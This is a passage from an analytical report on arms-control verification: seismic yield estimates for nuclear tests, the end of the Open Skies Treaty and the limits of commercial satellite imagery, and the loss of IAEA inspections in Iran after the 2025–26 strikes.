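The accusation that Moscow was breaking the 150-kiloton limit depended on how analysts converted seismic magnitude into explosive yield. Waves from Semipalatinsk travel through rock that absorbs less of their energy than the rock under Nevada, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. Richards and Zavales give a published formula for each site, in which m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

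Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Suppose the Soviet Union tests a device of exactly 150 kilotons, the largest yield permitted. The logarithm of 150 is about 2.18, so the second formula gives a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets log₁₀ Y = (6.08 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81, or about 2.67, which is a yield of roughly 465 kilotons, about three times the limit.

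| Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4.75 | 11 kilotons | 2.5 kilotons |
| 5.68 | 150 kilotons | 44 kilotons |
| 6.08 | 465 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

With the wrong formula, every Soviet test above about 44 kilotons would look like a violation. But American agencies already allowed for some difference between the sites, and the argument was over how much. The Semipalatinsk formula dates from 1992, after the dispute had ended. But *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) made essentially this case at the time, attributing false claims of cheating to a failure to account for geology. Amramina and Pilipenko recall that Soviet censors cut articles on the subject out of Western journals, even those that defended the Soviet Union.

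The superpowers had nearly written the same error into a treaty in 1960. The United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which it believed corresponded to about 20 kilotons, and the Soviet Union accepted the threshold a month later. By the later formulas, the threshold would have limited the Americans to about 11 kilotons and the Soviets to 2.5. The Soviets had a clue to the difference that March, when they exploded 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia and reported that its waves were as strong as those from a 5-kiloton test in Nevada. Latter rejected the claim because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it.

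An agreed magnitude would therefore have been a poor baseline, even if both sides read their instruments accurately. They also had to agree on how to convert magnitude to yield, and even the right formula leaves some uncertainty. At Semipalatinsk, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about 36 per cent, so a 150-kiloton explosion could be estimated at 204 kilotons. To reduce this uncertainty, scientists needed to record, at each site, a few explosions whose yields they knew from measurements close to the bomb.

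### From private stations to an official protocol

In 1988, the American and Soviet governments held the Joint Verification Experiment. Each side exploded a nuclear device at its own site while specialists from both countries measured the yield at close range. Amramina and Pilipenko say that both American and Soviet analysts used these results to conclude that no test at Semipalatinsk had ever exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. In June 1990, the governments signed a new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It allowed each side to measure the other's tests, inspect the test sites, and use three seismic stations in the testing country's network. The treaty entered into force that December.

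There is little evidence that NRDC's three stations led to the three in the protocol. American and Soviet negotiators had discussed automatic seismic stations on each other's territory as early as 1962, and had deadlocked then over the same numbers, three against seven. The 1988 experiment also used the administration's own method, CORRTEX. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to see it in April 1986, a month before NRDC signed anything, so the experiment can easily be explained without the private project.

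Documents from 1986 show that the project had some influence. The Soviet leadership adopted it as policy and used it to argue that Moscow was serious about verification. NRDC briefed members of Congress, and the House voted for a moratorium while the stations were being installed. Amramina and Pilipenko also credit the project with reviving the official talks. Yet the seismologists they interviewed said that specialists already knew most of the results. Cochran had similarly told reporters in 1986 that stations outside the Soviet Union were already good enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Joint Effort Aimed at Showing Verification* (1986), but he wanted to convince people who doubted it.

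The 1990 protocol would probably have happened without the project. Both governments had by then accepted inspections in the INF Treaty, and the Reagan administration had wanted better measurement of yields all along. The private stations may have brought agreement forward by getting Soviet officials used to foreign instruments and scientists, but nobody has shown by how much.

The monitoring network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a separate, older origin. *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020) traces it to the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body formed in 1976 that spent two decades designing and testing a monitoring system. The group's work is better evidence than NRDC's that technical work done before a treaty can be written into its text.

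### Was "unverifiable" an excuse?

Supporters of a test ban suspected that American officials called it unverifiable because they did not want one. *The politics of verification*, a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the same suspicion about anti-satellite weapons. The Reagan administration called a ban on them unverifiable, while many of its officials opposed any such agreement. The study adds that both superpowers made proposals they knew the other would reject. In the SALT talks, Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads, a condition the Soviets were almost certain to refuse.

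The administration's preference for CORRTEX fits the charge. A sensor next to an announced explosion can show whether it was larger than 150 kilotons but cannot detect a secret one, so it is useful only while testing continues. The American weapons laboratories were also developing X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions and needed the Nevada tests for that work. Amramina and Pilipenko add that the agencies that funded verification research and the organisations that did it had an interest in further tests.

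Some of the technical doubts were also well founded. In a 1966 American experiment in Mississippi, setting off the explosion in a salt cavity, a technique called decoupling, weakened the main seismic signal by a factor of about 60. This was far less than Latter had predicted but enough to hide a small test from distant stations. Higher frequencies were weakened less, which is one reason seismologists wanted stations close to the site. Sceptics could also cite the Soviet practice of ordering instruments off before each test.

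We can partly test the charge by asking whether support for a ban grew as monitoring improved, as it should have if verification had been the main objection. Support grew abroad, but not enough in Washington, where the Senate rejected the comprehensive treaty by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999. Opponents still argued that very small tests could escape detection, and that the United States might need to test again to keep its weapons reliable. Better seismometers had no bearing on the second argument. Many officials and senators were probably sincere in worrying about cheating, but would have opposed a ban even without that worry.

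### A network without a treaty in force

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, with 170 seismic stations and others that detect sound waves in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Richards and Zavales expected its 50 primary seismic stations to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. By the Semipalatinsk formula, an explosion of only about 25 tons would produce an event of that size if it took place in hard rock and nobody tried to muffle it.

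Outsiders now have a good deal of their own seismic data. To find out how strongly a small test would shake the ground, JASON downloaded the public record of North Korea's 2006 explosion from a station 371 kilometres away. The explosion had a magnitude of 4.3, which corresponds to a yield of about 0.6 kilotons. JASON also calculated that 400 iPhone 5 motion sensors, or ten sensors costing $140 each, could together detect a 1-kiloton test at about that distance. This is open-source monitoring in the full sense, since nobody needs North Korea's permission to measure seismic waves that cross its border.

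A working network could make ratification less urgent. Countries that have signed the treaty receive the network's data whether or not they ratify, so a reluctant government can get most of the monitoring without accepting the legal obligation. But the network cannot explain the 1999 vote. It was only partly built at the time, and opponents in the Senate complained that monitoring was too weak, which is the opposite of what the substitution claim predicts. Since then the major nuclear powers have observed voluntary moratoriums, which may have done more than the network to make the treaty seem less urgent. Showing that the network itself weakened the case for ratification would require evidence that officials or legislators cited it as a reason to wait.

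The network cannot provide on-site inspections, which members can request only after the treaty enters into force. This limit became important in the dispute over alleged secret tests. In November 2025 President Trump said that China and Russia were testing in secret, which both denied. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to conceal such work. The treaty organisation replied that its network had detected nothing at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear test explosion.

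Another American official then pointed to a magnitude 2.75 event near China's Lop Nor test site, which a station in Kazakhstan had recorded. The organisation confirmed that the station had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart but said it could not determine their cause from this data alone.

Under the hard-rock formula, magnitude 2.75 corresponds to about five tons of explosive, small enough for an ordinary industrial blast. If a cavity had weakened the signal by a factor of 30, as one did in a Soviet experiment in 1976, the same reading could come from a nuclear explosion of hundreds of tons. Independent seismologists can check the time and rough location of such a signal and look for features more typical of an earthquake, but they cannot tell from a few weak traces whether an explosion was nuclear. The United States has accused Russia of experiments with even smaller yields,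 which may produce no signal that anyone outside the site could recognise.

An inspection team at Lop Nor could look for a cavity, drilling equipment or leftover radioactivity, but neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty that would allow such an inspection.

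## The Open Skies Treaty and commercial satellite imagery

Unlike the comprehensive test ban, the Open Skies Treaty took effect, and its members could legally photograph one another from the air. The United States gave up that right in 2020. A US official's argument that commercial satellites now did the same job is one of the clearest public statements of the claim that open-source monitoring can replace formal agreements.

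### What the treaty gave its members

President Eisenhower proposed mutual overflights in 1955, and the Soviet Union rejected them as espionage. George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed a treaty in 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). It entered into force in 2002 and had 34 members before the United States withdrew. Each member had to open its whole territory to unarmed observation aircraft. The host could ask for changes to a route because of weather or flight safety, but it could not put a military base off limits.

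Quotas capped flights at 42 a year for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 or fewer for everyone else, according to SIPRI. The treaty also required that ordinary cameras have a ground resolution no finer than 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that would blur into one. This is enough to tell a tank from a truck, but not to study the electronics on either. Members had to certify any new sensor jointly, and it had to be commercially available to all of them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. Officials from the host country flew on the aircraft. Afterwards the observing and host countries both had the data, and any other member could buy a copy.

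Members made about 1,500 flights up to October 2019, or roughly 84 a year across the whole treaty area. The host country had 72 hours' notice of each visit, enough time to suspend a sensitive exercise. The treaty put no limit on anyone's weapons, so the flights were cooperative monitoring rather than verification. Their history is therefore only indirect evidence about inspections that check a limit.

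### The argument that satellites had replaced the flights

When the Trump administration announced on 21 May 2020 that it would leave the treaty, its arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, argued that commercial imagery met the treaty's original purpose of building confidence in Europe. "You can download commercial imagery today in a matter of seconds," he said. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports his remarks and the objections to them. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published a fuller version of the argument, saying that allies could now get cheap, unclassified and easily shared satellite pictures and did not need fleets of expensive aircraft. The *Cotton Statement on Withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty* (2020), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, called the treaty "as outdated and irrelevant as the VHS recorder".

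An earlier, similar argument concerned the US government's own satellites rather than commercial ones. In October 2019 Cotton and Senator Ted Cruz introduced a resolution calling for withdrawal on the grounds that the government had technology of its own that left the flights with little to add, according to JURIST's *Senators Ted Cruz and Tom Cotton introduce resolution to withdraw US* (2019). That was already true in 1992. Most analysts agreed then that the flights would tell Washington little it could not learn from its own satellites, and it signed anyway, largely for the sake of countries that had none. American spy satellites therefore cannot explain why the United States left 28 years later, but by then those other countries had become able to buy satellite images.

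### Was imagery a cause or a justification?

The United States officially justified leaving the treaty by pointing to Russia's restrictions on flights. Russia had limited flights over Kaliningrad, its enclave between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a Polish aircraft had disrupted the only international airport there in 2014 by flying back and forth. It also barred flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Russia recognises these two breakaway regions of Georgia as states, and it cited a treaty rule about borders with non-members. The United States responded by limiting flights over Hawaii and a missile defence site in Alaska. In February 2020 Russia allowed a longer flight over Kaliningrad, which an American ambassador called very cooperative. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, replied that Russia still treated its obligations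 as optional.

Secretary of State Mike Pompeo also alleged that Russia appeared to be using its flights to help target infrastructure in the United States and Europe. Ford declined to give details and conceded that this would not break the treaty. In 2016 a vice admiral had told Congress that the flights added only incrementally to what Russia learned by other means. Cost was also part of the debate. According to the American Security Project, the 2019 defence budget included $146 million for a new aircraft, which is a small expense for the Pentagon.

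Critics pointed out that the espionage and redundancy arguments conflict, because Russia gains little by flying a camera over America if anyone can download better pictures. The administration had a partial answer, since Russia's satellites were weaker than America's and the flights could have been more useful to Russia. But Russia could also buy commercial images, which were sharper than those the treaty allowed its aircraft to take.

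Pompeo said that the administration might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. Reif and Bugos (2020) report in *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty* that Trump saw a "very good chance" of a new agreement. Neither offer makes much sense if the flights had become pointless, although few observers thought the offers were serious. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*, the Pentagon promised to explore giving allies more imagery to fill any gaps, so it evidently expected some.

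Commercial imagery looks much more like a justification for leaving the treaty than a cause. It probably made the decision easier to defend, since officials could tell allies that they would still have pictures. But the administration would most likely have left even if nobody sold satellite images. Cotton and Cruz had spent months attacking the treaty over espionage, cost and Russian violations, and the administration had left the INF Treaty the year before, also citing Russian violations.

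### What the flights added for allies

Defenders of the treaty had never made the information it gave the United States their main argument. Ambassador John Hawes, who represented the United States in the negotiations, told the Senate that the flights would greatly improve most other members' ability to gather information for themselves (quoted in Woolf 2019). He expected the United States to benefit indirectly, because its partners would be better informed and more secure.

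Billingslea's argument answers this well as far as the pictures go. Planet Labs, a Californian company with more than 200 satellites, can photograph most of the Earth's land every day without giving notice, and Russia cannot refuse. Satellites still leave some gaps. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that aircraft could follow Russian railway lines that are hard to capture in one satellite pass, which helped analysts work out how Russia might move nuclear warheads. The United States also used flights to preview sites it would inspect under New START, so the flights supported verification instead of replacing it.

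Satellites are less able to replace the agreed status of treaty images. Under the treaty, the observed country had approved the camera, put its own people on the aircraft and kept a copy of the data. If Poland had altered a picture of a Russian base, Russia could have produced the original. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, warned in 2020 that governments would contest commercial images and call them "unofficial, doctored, biased". American officials also need time to declassify secret satellite images before sharing them, whereas the United States could give treaty images to Ukraine without that step. Defense One's *Trump's STRATCOM Pick Declines to Endorse Open-Skies Withdrawal* (2019) noted this benefit, though it ranked American satellites far above the two ageing aircraft.

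The flights also brought officers from rival militaries together. Two German researchers quoted in The Moscow Times (2021) said the treaty's unique feature was that the observers and the observed could sit in the same aircraft. Members' diplomats met every month in Vienna to deal with complaints. The trust this created is hard to measure, and the years of argument over Kaliningrad suggest that it had limits. Still, eleven European members publicly regretted the American decision, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Commercial imagery was supposed to be an adequate substitute for these countries, but they did not accept it as one.

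### After the two withdrawals

The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia began its own in January 2021 and left that December. As a candidate, Joe Biden had criticised Trump's decision, but in May 2021 his administration told Moscow that the United States would not rejoin. It cited Russia's failure to return to compliance and had warned allies that rejoining could send Moscow the wrong message. By early June the Air Force had retired both of its Open Skies aircraft. The treaty stayed in force among the remaining members, but they could no longer use it to fly over Russia.

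Trump's new agreement never came, and there is no public sign that either government offered terms for a successor. The Fulcrum describes how analysts still disagree about whether anything should replace the treaty. The closest thing to a replacement was the Pentagon's promise of extra imagery, which was a favour to allies and gave nobody a right to observe Russia. Biden's refusal to rejoin is more telling than Trump's withdrawal because Biden had supported the treaty. His administration's stated reasons for staying out included the relationship with Russia but not commercial imagery.

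### Who can switch off commercial imagery

Since 1992 every American satellite imaging company has needed a government licence. The licence lets the government order the company to withhold images on national security grounds, a power called "shutter control". The *Columbia Journalism Review* article *Blind Spots* (2026) says that the government has never formally used this power. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the capacity of the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan at high resolution. A 2020 rule change limited any such order to the smallest area and shortest time necessary.

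The US government can also cut off supply by withholding commercial imagery it has bought. In March 2025, when Trump paused aid and intelligence to Ukraine, the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified imagery of this kind. The suspension did not ban sales, and Ukraine could look for other suppliers, but it lost a source of imagery during a war because of a political dispute with the country that provided it.

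The restrictions of 2026 were much broader. On 6 March, a week into the American and Israeli war with Iran, Planet put a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the hold to two weeks and added all of Iran. Planet and its competitor Vantor insisted that these decisions were their own and not government orders, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April Planet told customers that it would indefinitely withhold images of the region taken since 9 March, because the US government had asked all providers to do so. Shakil (2026) reported that Planet expected the policy to last until the war ended.

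The government called its request voluntary, so it did not have to show that the area was as small or the period as short as possible. Companies had reasons to agree. Defence and intelligence work, for example, is Planet's fastest-growing business and grew by more than half in the year before.

The request addressed a real danger, since up-to-date pictures of a base can help an enemy aim at it. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, accepted this but said a two-week delay had already solved the problem. He suspected the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. Commercial images had recently helped reporters show that an American strike had probably hit an Iranian school, killing 175 people. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had its own sources.

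SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reports that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery by July. In November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relayed a New York Times report of restrictions across wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed. The House Intelligence Committee had also asked for a plan to regulate imaging companies that hold government contracts.

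Other suppliers filled part of the gap. Journalists bought pictures from Airbus in France for a few hundred dollars each, and European firms gained business from energy traders and insurers, as SpaceNews' *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap* describes. Many also used the free but less detailed images from Copernicus, the European Union's satellite programme. In May the United States asked the EU to delay these images too, and in July the EU agreed. The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026) delays data from two types of Copernicus satellite by 24 hours. The published coordinates enclose about 100,000 square kilometres of sea in and around the Gulf of Oman. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) notes that the United States was blockading Iran at the time, so the likely aim was to protect ships.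 The European delay is far milder than Planet's and its terms are public, but the decision sets no end date.

### Checking a doubtful image

A blackout also makes forgery harder to expose. During the war Iran released satellite images that it said showed more than a hundred successful strikes on bases used by the United States and its partners. Iran had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Washington Post reporters compared the pictures with the latest high-resolution Planet images they could get and with newer, blurrier ones from Copernicus. The pictures appeared to be genuine. Including damage they found in older Planet images, the reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 American military sites, many more than officials had acknowledged.

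This is the independent confirmation that JASON recommended, and it worked even though the first source was a party to the war, but less well than usual. One of the reporters, Evan Hill, told CJR that recent Planet images would have let them measure the damage more precisely and be fully confident that the pictures were real. Benjamin Strick, an independent investigator, said that outside checks matter most in the first one to three days after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. A two-week delay misses that period, which could give a forger time to spread a false picture or a government time to dismiss a true one as fake.

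### A vendor's permission and a treaty right

Either source of images can be interrupted. Under the treaty, the country being observed could obstruct flights, as Russia did over Kaliningrad, and the pandemic grounded all flights from March 2020. Russia can't obstruct an American satellite company in this way, but the US government can restrict the company's images, and the company can decide to withhold them.

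The treaty and commercial imagery also differ in what happens when access ends. The United States had to give six months' notice before leaving the treaty, and the other members held a conference to discuss the consequences. If a host restricted a flight, the observing country could complain to the commission in Vienna and restrict flights over its own territory in return. Planet notified its customers by email, and they lost four weeks of past images as well as future ones. They could only ask the company for case-by-case exceptions.

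A government can reduce this risk by buying from companies in several countries or by launching its own satellites. CJR reports that interest in national systems rose after Ukraine's access was suspended. An ally that has neither option and relies on images from Washington is in the weakest position. The Pentagon offered its allies that arrangement in 2020 to make up for the lost flights, and the United States suspended a similar one for Ukraine five years later.

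## Iran's nuclear programme: public exposure, inspections and their loss

Commercial satellite images helped bring Iran's nuclear programme into public view in 2002. In the years that followed, international inspectors weighed the uranium and counted the centrifuges. Since June 2025, satellite images have been almost the only view inspectors have of the programme's most important sites.

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building a nuclear fuel plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Some reactors need heavy water, which can also help a country make plutonium. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images of both sites. Its analysts concluded that the underground halls at Natanz were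 for enriching uranium in centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while bombs need about 90 per cent.

Inspectors would have gone to Natanz even without the pictures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs "safeguards", which check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked Iran's vice-president about both sites in September 2002, three months before the institute published anything. Iran agreed to an October visit but then put it off until February 2003. The pictures appeared during this delay and may have made a longer one awkward, but nobody has shown that they changed the date.

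How much credit the exiles deserve is less clear. According to later press accounts, American intelligence agencies were already watching Natanz, and Western officials may have told the IAEA about it before August. Some accounts also suggest that Israeli intelligence supplied the exiles' information, which would make the public exposure partly a leak of secret intelligence. Publicity still mattered because Washington was then accusing Iraq of hiding weapons that were never found, and other governments could dismiss a private American warning about Iran more easily than a picture anyone could buy. The false claims about Iraq also gave independent analysts another reason to do their own research, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*.

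The images did not prove a violation, because the rules at the time required Iran to submit a new facility's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived (note in IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). In 2003, inspectors established that Iran had violated its obligations by not reporting uranium it imported in 1991. Their swabs at Natanz also picked up particles of highly enriched uranium, many of which probably came from second-hand Pakistani equipment. Iran then admitted that it had secretly tested centrifuges with uranium gas in Tehran.

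In October 2003 the British, French and German foreign ministers went to Tehran, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. Iran applied the protocol from that December until February 2006 but never brought it into force. Besides the photographs, Iran faced a 31 October deadline set by the IAEA's board, and American troops had just overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq.

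### What the 2015 agreement measured

According to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025), the IAEA's inquiry into Iran's covert work lasted until 2015. That July, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to accept limits on things that satellites cannot measure, in return for sanctions relief. For 15 years it could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas, uranium hexafluoride. It also had to cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104.

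Inspectors had already provided the baseline these limits needed by reporting on Iran's stockpile and centrifuges every few months. The agreement extended their work to the supply chain, allowing them to monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and track uranium from the ore mills for 25 years.

| Question | What imagery can show | What inspectors can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Is Iran building a plant? | Construction on the surface, and underground halls before workers cover them | What the plant is for, from its design and a walk through it |
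| How highly enriched is the uranium? | Nothing | The exact level, from samples and monitors on the pipes |
| How much uranium is there? | Nothing, though it can show activity at a storage site | The mass, by weighing cylinders and checking records |
| How many centrifuges are there? | At most a rough upper limit, from the size of a hall | A count of machines, and of new parts as workshops make them |
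| Has anyone moved material? | Vehicles at an entrance, on days with a clear picture | Whether anyone broke a seal or passed a camera |
| Did secret nuclear work take place? | Demolition, new buildings or scraped soil | Uranium traces, from swabs |

Uranium is also very compact. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when inspectors lost track of it, or about 650 kilograms as hexafluoride. Solid hexafluoride weighs about 5.1 kilograms a litre, so the stock would occupy less than 130 litres. Iran would have to divide it among small cylinders for safety, but an ordinary truck could carry them.

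The agreement also set a time limit for disputes over undeclared sites. Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle a request for access. A commission of the parties then had seven days to decide, by five votes out of eight if necessary, and Iran had three more days to comply. Critics objected that Iran could clean up a site in those 24 days.

Uranium traces are hard to remove, however. In 2020, inspectors used the Additional Protocol to take environmental samples at one of two sites of concern, according to Crisis Group. The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 because it had failed to explain traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The critics had a better case about weapons work that uses no uranium, such as testing conventional explosives, because it leaves less behind.

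The IAEA (2025) put the cost of applying the Additional Protocol and monitoring the deal at €10.4 million a year, which is low by military standards. Of that, €4.6 million came from outside the agency's regular budget.

The agreement broke down despite good verification. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits when President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to exceed them the following year. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and barred inspectors from its centrifuge workshops, so the agency lost count of the centrifuges four years before they were bombed.

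### What inspectors lost after June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the day of the board's finding, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors. They still have not seen the new plant. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is, though diplomats suspect it is in tunnels at Isfahan.

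By late February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the strikes had not hit, but into none of those it said had been attacked, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. Russia had insisted on the 2025 visits there to meet the terms of its nuclear cooperation with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

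The agency's latest report, dated 13 November 2026, still relies on stockpile figures from June 2025. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors cannot verify the location or state of the 440.9 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium. They also don't know where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched material is. The IAEA's June report breaks this second figure down:

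- 184.1 kilograms enriched up to 20 per cent
- 6,024.4 kilograms enriched up to 5 per cent
- 2,391.1 kilograms enriched up to 2 per cent

A further 834.4 kilograms of enriched uranium was in other chemical forms. The figure for uranium enriched to 60 per cent is partly an estimate, because inspectors had verified only 432.9 kilograms of it.

The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The Straits Times reports that the agency believes more than 200 kilograms of the stock remains at one site. That would be enough for nearly five bombs and would leave up to 240 kilograms elsewhere or destroyed.

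The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by mid-November 2026 it had not done so in Iran for 17 months. Even if inspectors return, the old figure of 441 kilograms may not be much use as a baseline. If they found 399 kilograms, for example, the missing 42 would contain enough uranium-235 for one bomb, and inspectors would have to decide whether it was under rubble, had leaked away or was in another tunnel.

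### What public images have settled

Images have made it possible to answer many questions about damage above ground. In March 2026 the IAEA used commercial images to report damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to the heavy water plant near Arak. It also identified a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

Images have been much less useful for working out what Iran is doing now. Around the end of January, the Associated Press published Planet Labs pictures of new roofs over two bombed buildings at Isfahan and Natanz. The roofs blocked the satellites' view, according to Israel National News' *New satellite footage shows Iran taking steps to protect Isfahan nuclear site*. On 8 February another satellite photographed the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, two of them completely buried in soil. The Institute for Science and International Security inferred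 that Iran feared an air strike or a commando raid, and said it could have moved sensitive material inside. The Times of Israel's *Satellite images show all entrances to Iran's Isfahan nuclear site* (2026) quotes this analysis. The fear was reasonable, since the attack came 20 days later, but it isn't definite evidence about the uranium.

Later in the year, *Satellite images show Iran rebuilding suspected nuclear weapons site* (Crissy, 2026) described extensive repairs at Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex that researchers had linked to past weapons work. Iran had reportedly promised to freeze its nuclear programme during talks with Washington, but pictures of repairs cannot show whether nuclear work had resumed. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more construction at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground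 site, in 2026 than in any earlier year. Yet the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that in October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair its damaged nuclear facilities.

These findings are compatible, because Grossi was talking about damaged nuclear facilities, and neither Taleghan 2 nor Pickaxe Mountain is on the IAEA's list of the 22 facilities that Iran has declared. So a return to routine inspections might not give inspectors access to either site. They would probably need the Additional Protocol or a new agreement.

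### How the IAEA uses outside information

The IAEA analyses commercial images itself and uses them mainly to decide what to ask for. Early in 2026 its analysts noticed regular vehicle traffic near the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. On 6 February the agency wrote to Iran about the traffic and asked to inspect the tunnels and check the uranium. Iran replied the same day that the site had been illegally attacked and that Iran could not carry out normal safeguards. The agency also saw activity at the Natanz and Fordow enrichment sites, but said in its February report that it could not confirm the "nature and purpose" of the work without access.

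This is close to the cueing that JASON recommended, except that the agency can only make requests after a cue. Under a working safeguards agreement, inspectors could have gone to the tunnels, weighed the cylinders and put seals on them.

The IAEA is more cautious about analysis by outsiders. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* reports that outside analysts' interventions provoke "pushback" from the agency. UN bodies that use open sources, and their member governments, worry about whether those sources are neutral. Outside analysts may also have different interests from those governments.

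This caution is practical, because the agency's findings have to persuade governments that distrust Washington, and a finding that depended on a Washington research group would be easier to attack. Even without such dependence, China and Russia joined Iran in September 2026 in calling the board's decision against Iran a threat to "a technical matter", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

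Iran also suspects inspectors of spying. In November the United States offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward could tempt inspectors into "clandestine intelligence gathering". Grossi had to assure Iran that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

### Have governments learned to manage without inspectors?

The governments with the best imagery still want inspectors in Iran. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution of 9 September 2026 that reported Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. The board passed it by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. They called the agency's work "indispensable" in a joint statement that month, which the UK government published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections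 resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four governments pressed Iran again on 19 November to let inspectors back into the bombed sites.

Passing a resolution commits governments to little, particularly when Russia and China can veto any action by the Security Council. But Iran also behaves as if its opponents still value inspections. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a wider agreement. A deputy foreign minister said in November that inspectors could not enter damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. If Western governments could learn enough from satellites, Iran would have little to gain by withholding access.

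Public images have helped keep Iran's nuclear programme in the news and given the IAEA specific questions to put to Iran, but they have not brought inspectors back. Iran's reasons for refusing inspections have little to do with how much outsiders can see. American and Israeli attacks have twice followed IAEA findings, in June 2025 and February 2026, and Iran accuses both countries of using inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Iran fears that inspectors' reports will help its enemies choose targets, which is an extreme case of the transparency–security trade-off. More public images do not reduce that fear and may increase it.

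There are some signs that Washington is replacing formal agreements, but with force and secret intelligence rather than open-source monitoring. Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme, and on 12 November 2026 he suggested he didn't need a deal to end the war. Pictures of wrecked buildings may make such claims more convincing to the public, but they cannot show what happened to the uranium. There is no evidence that the pictures shaped his decision.

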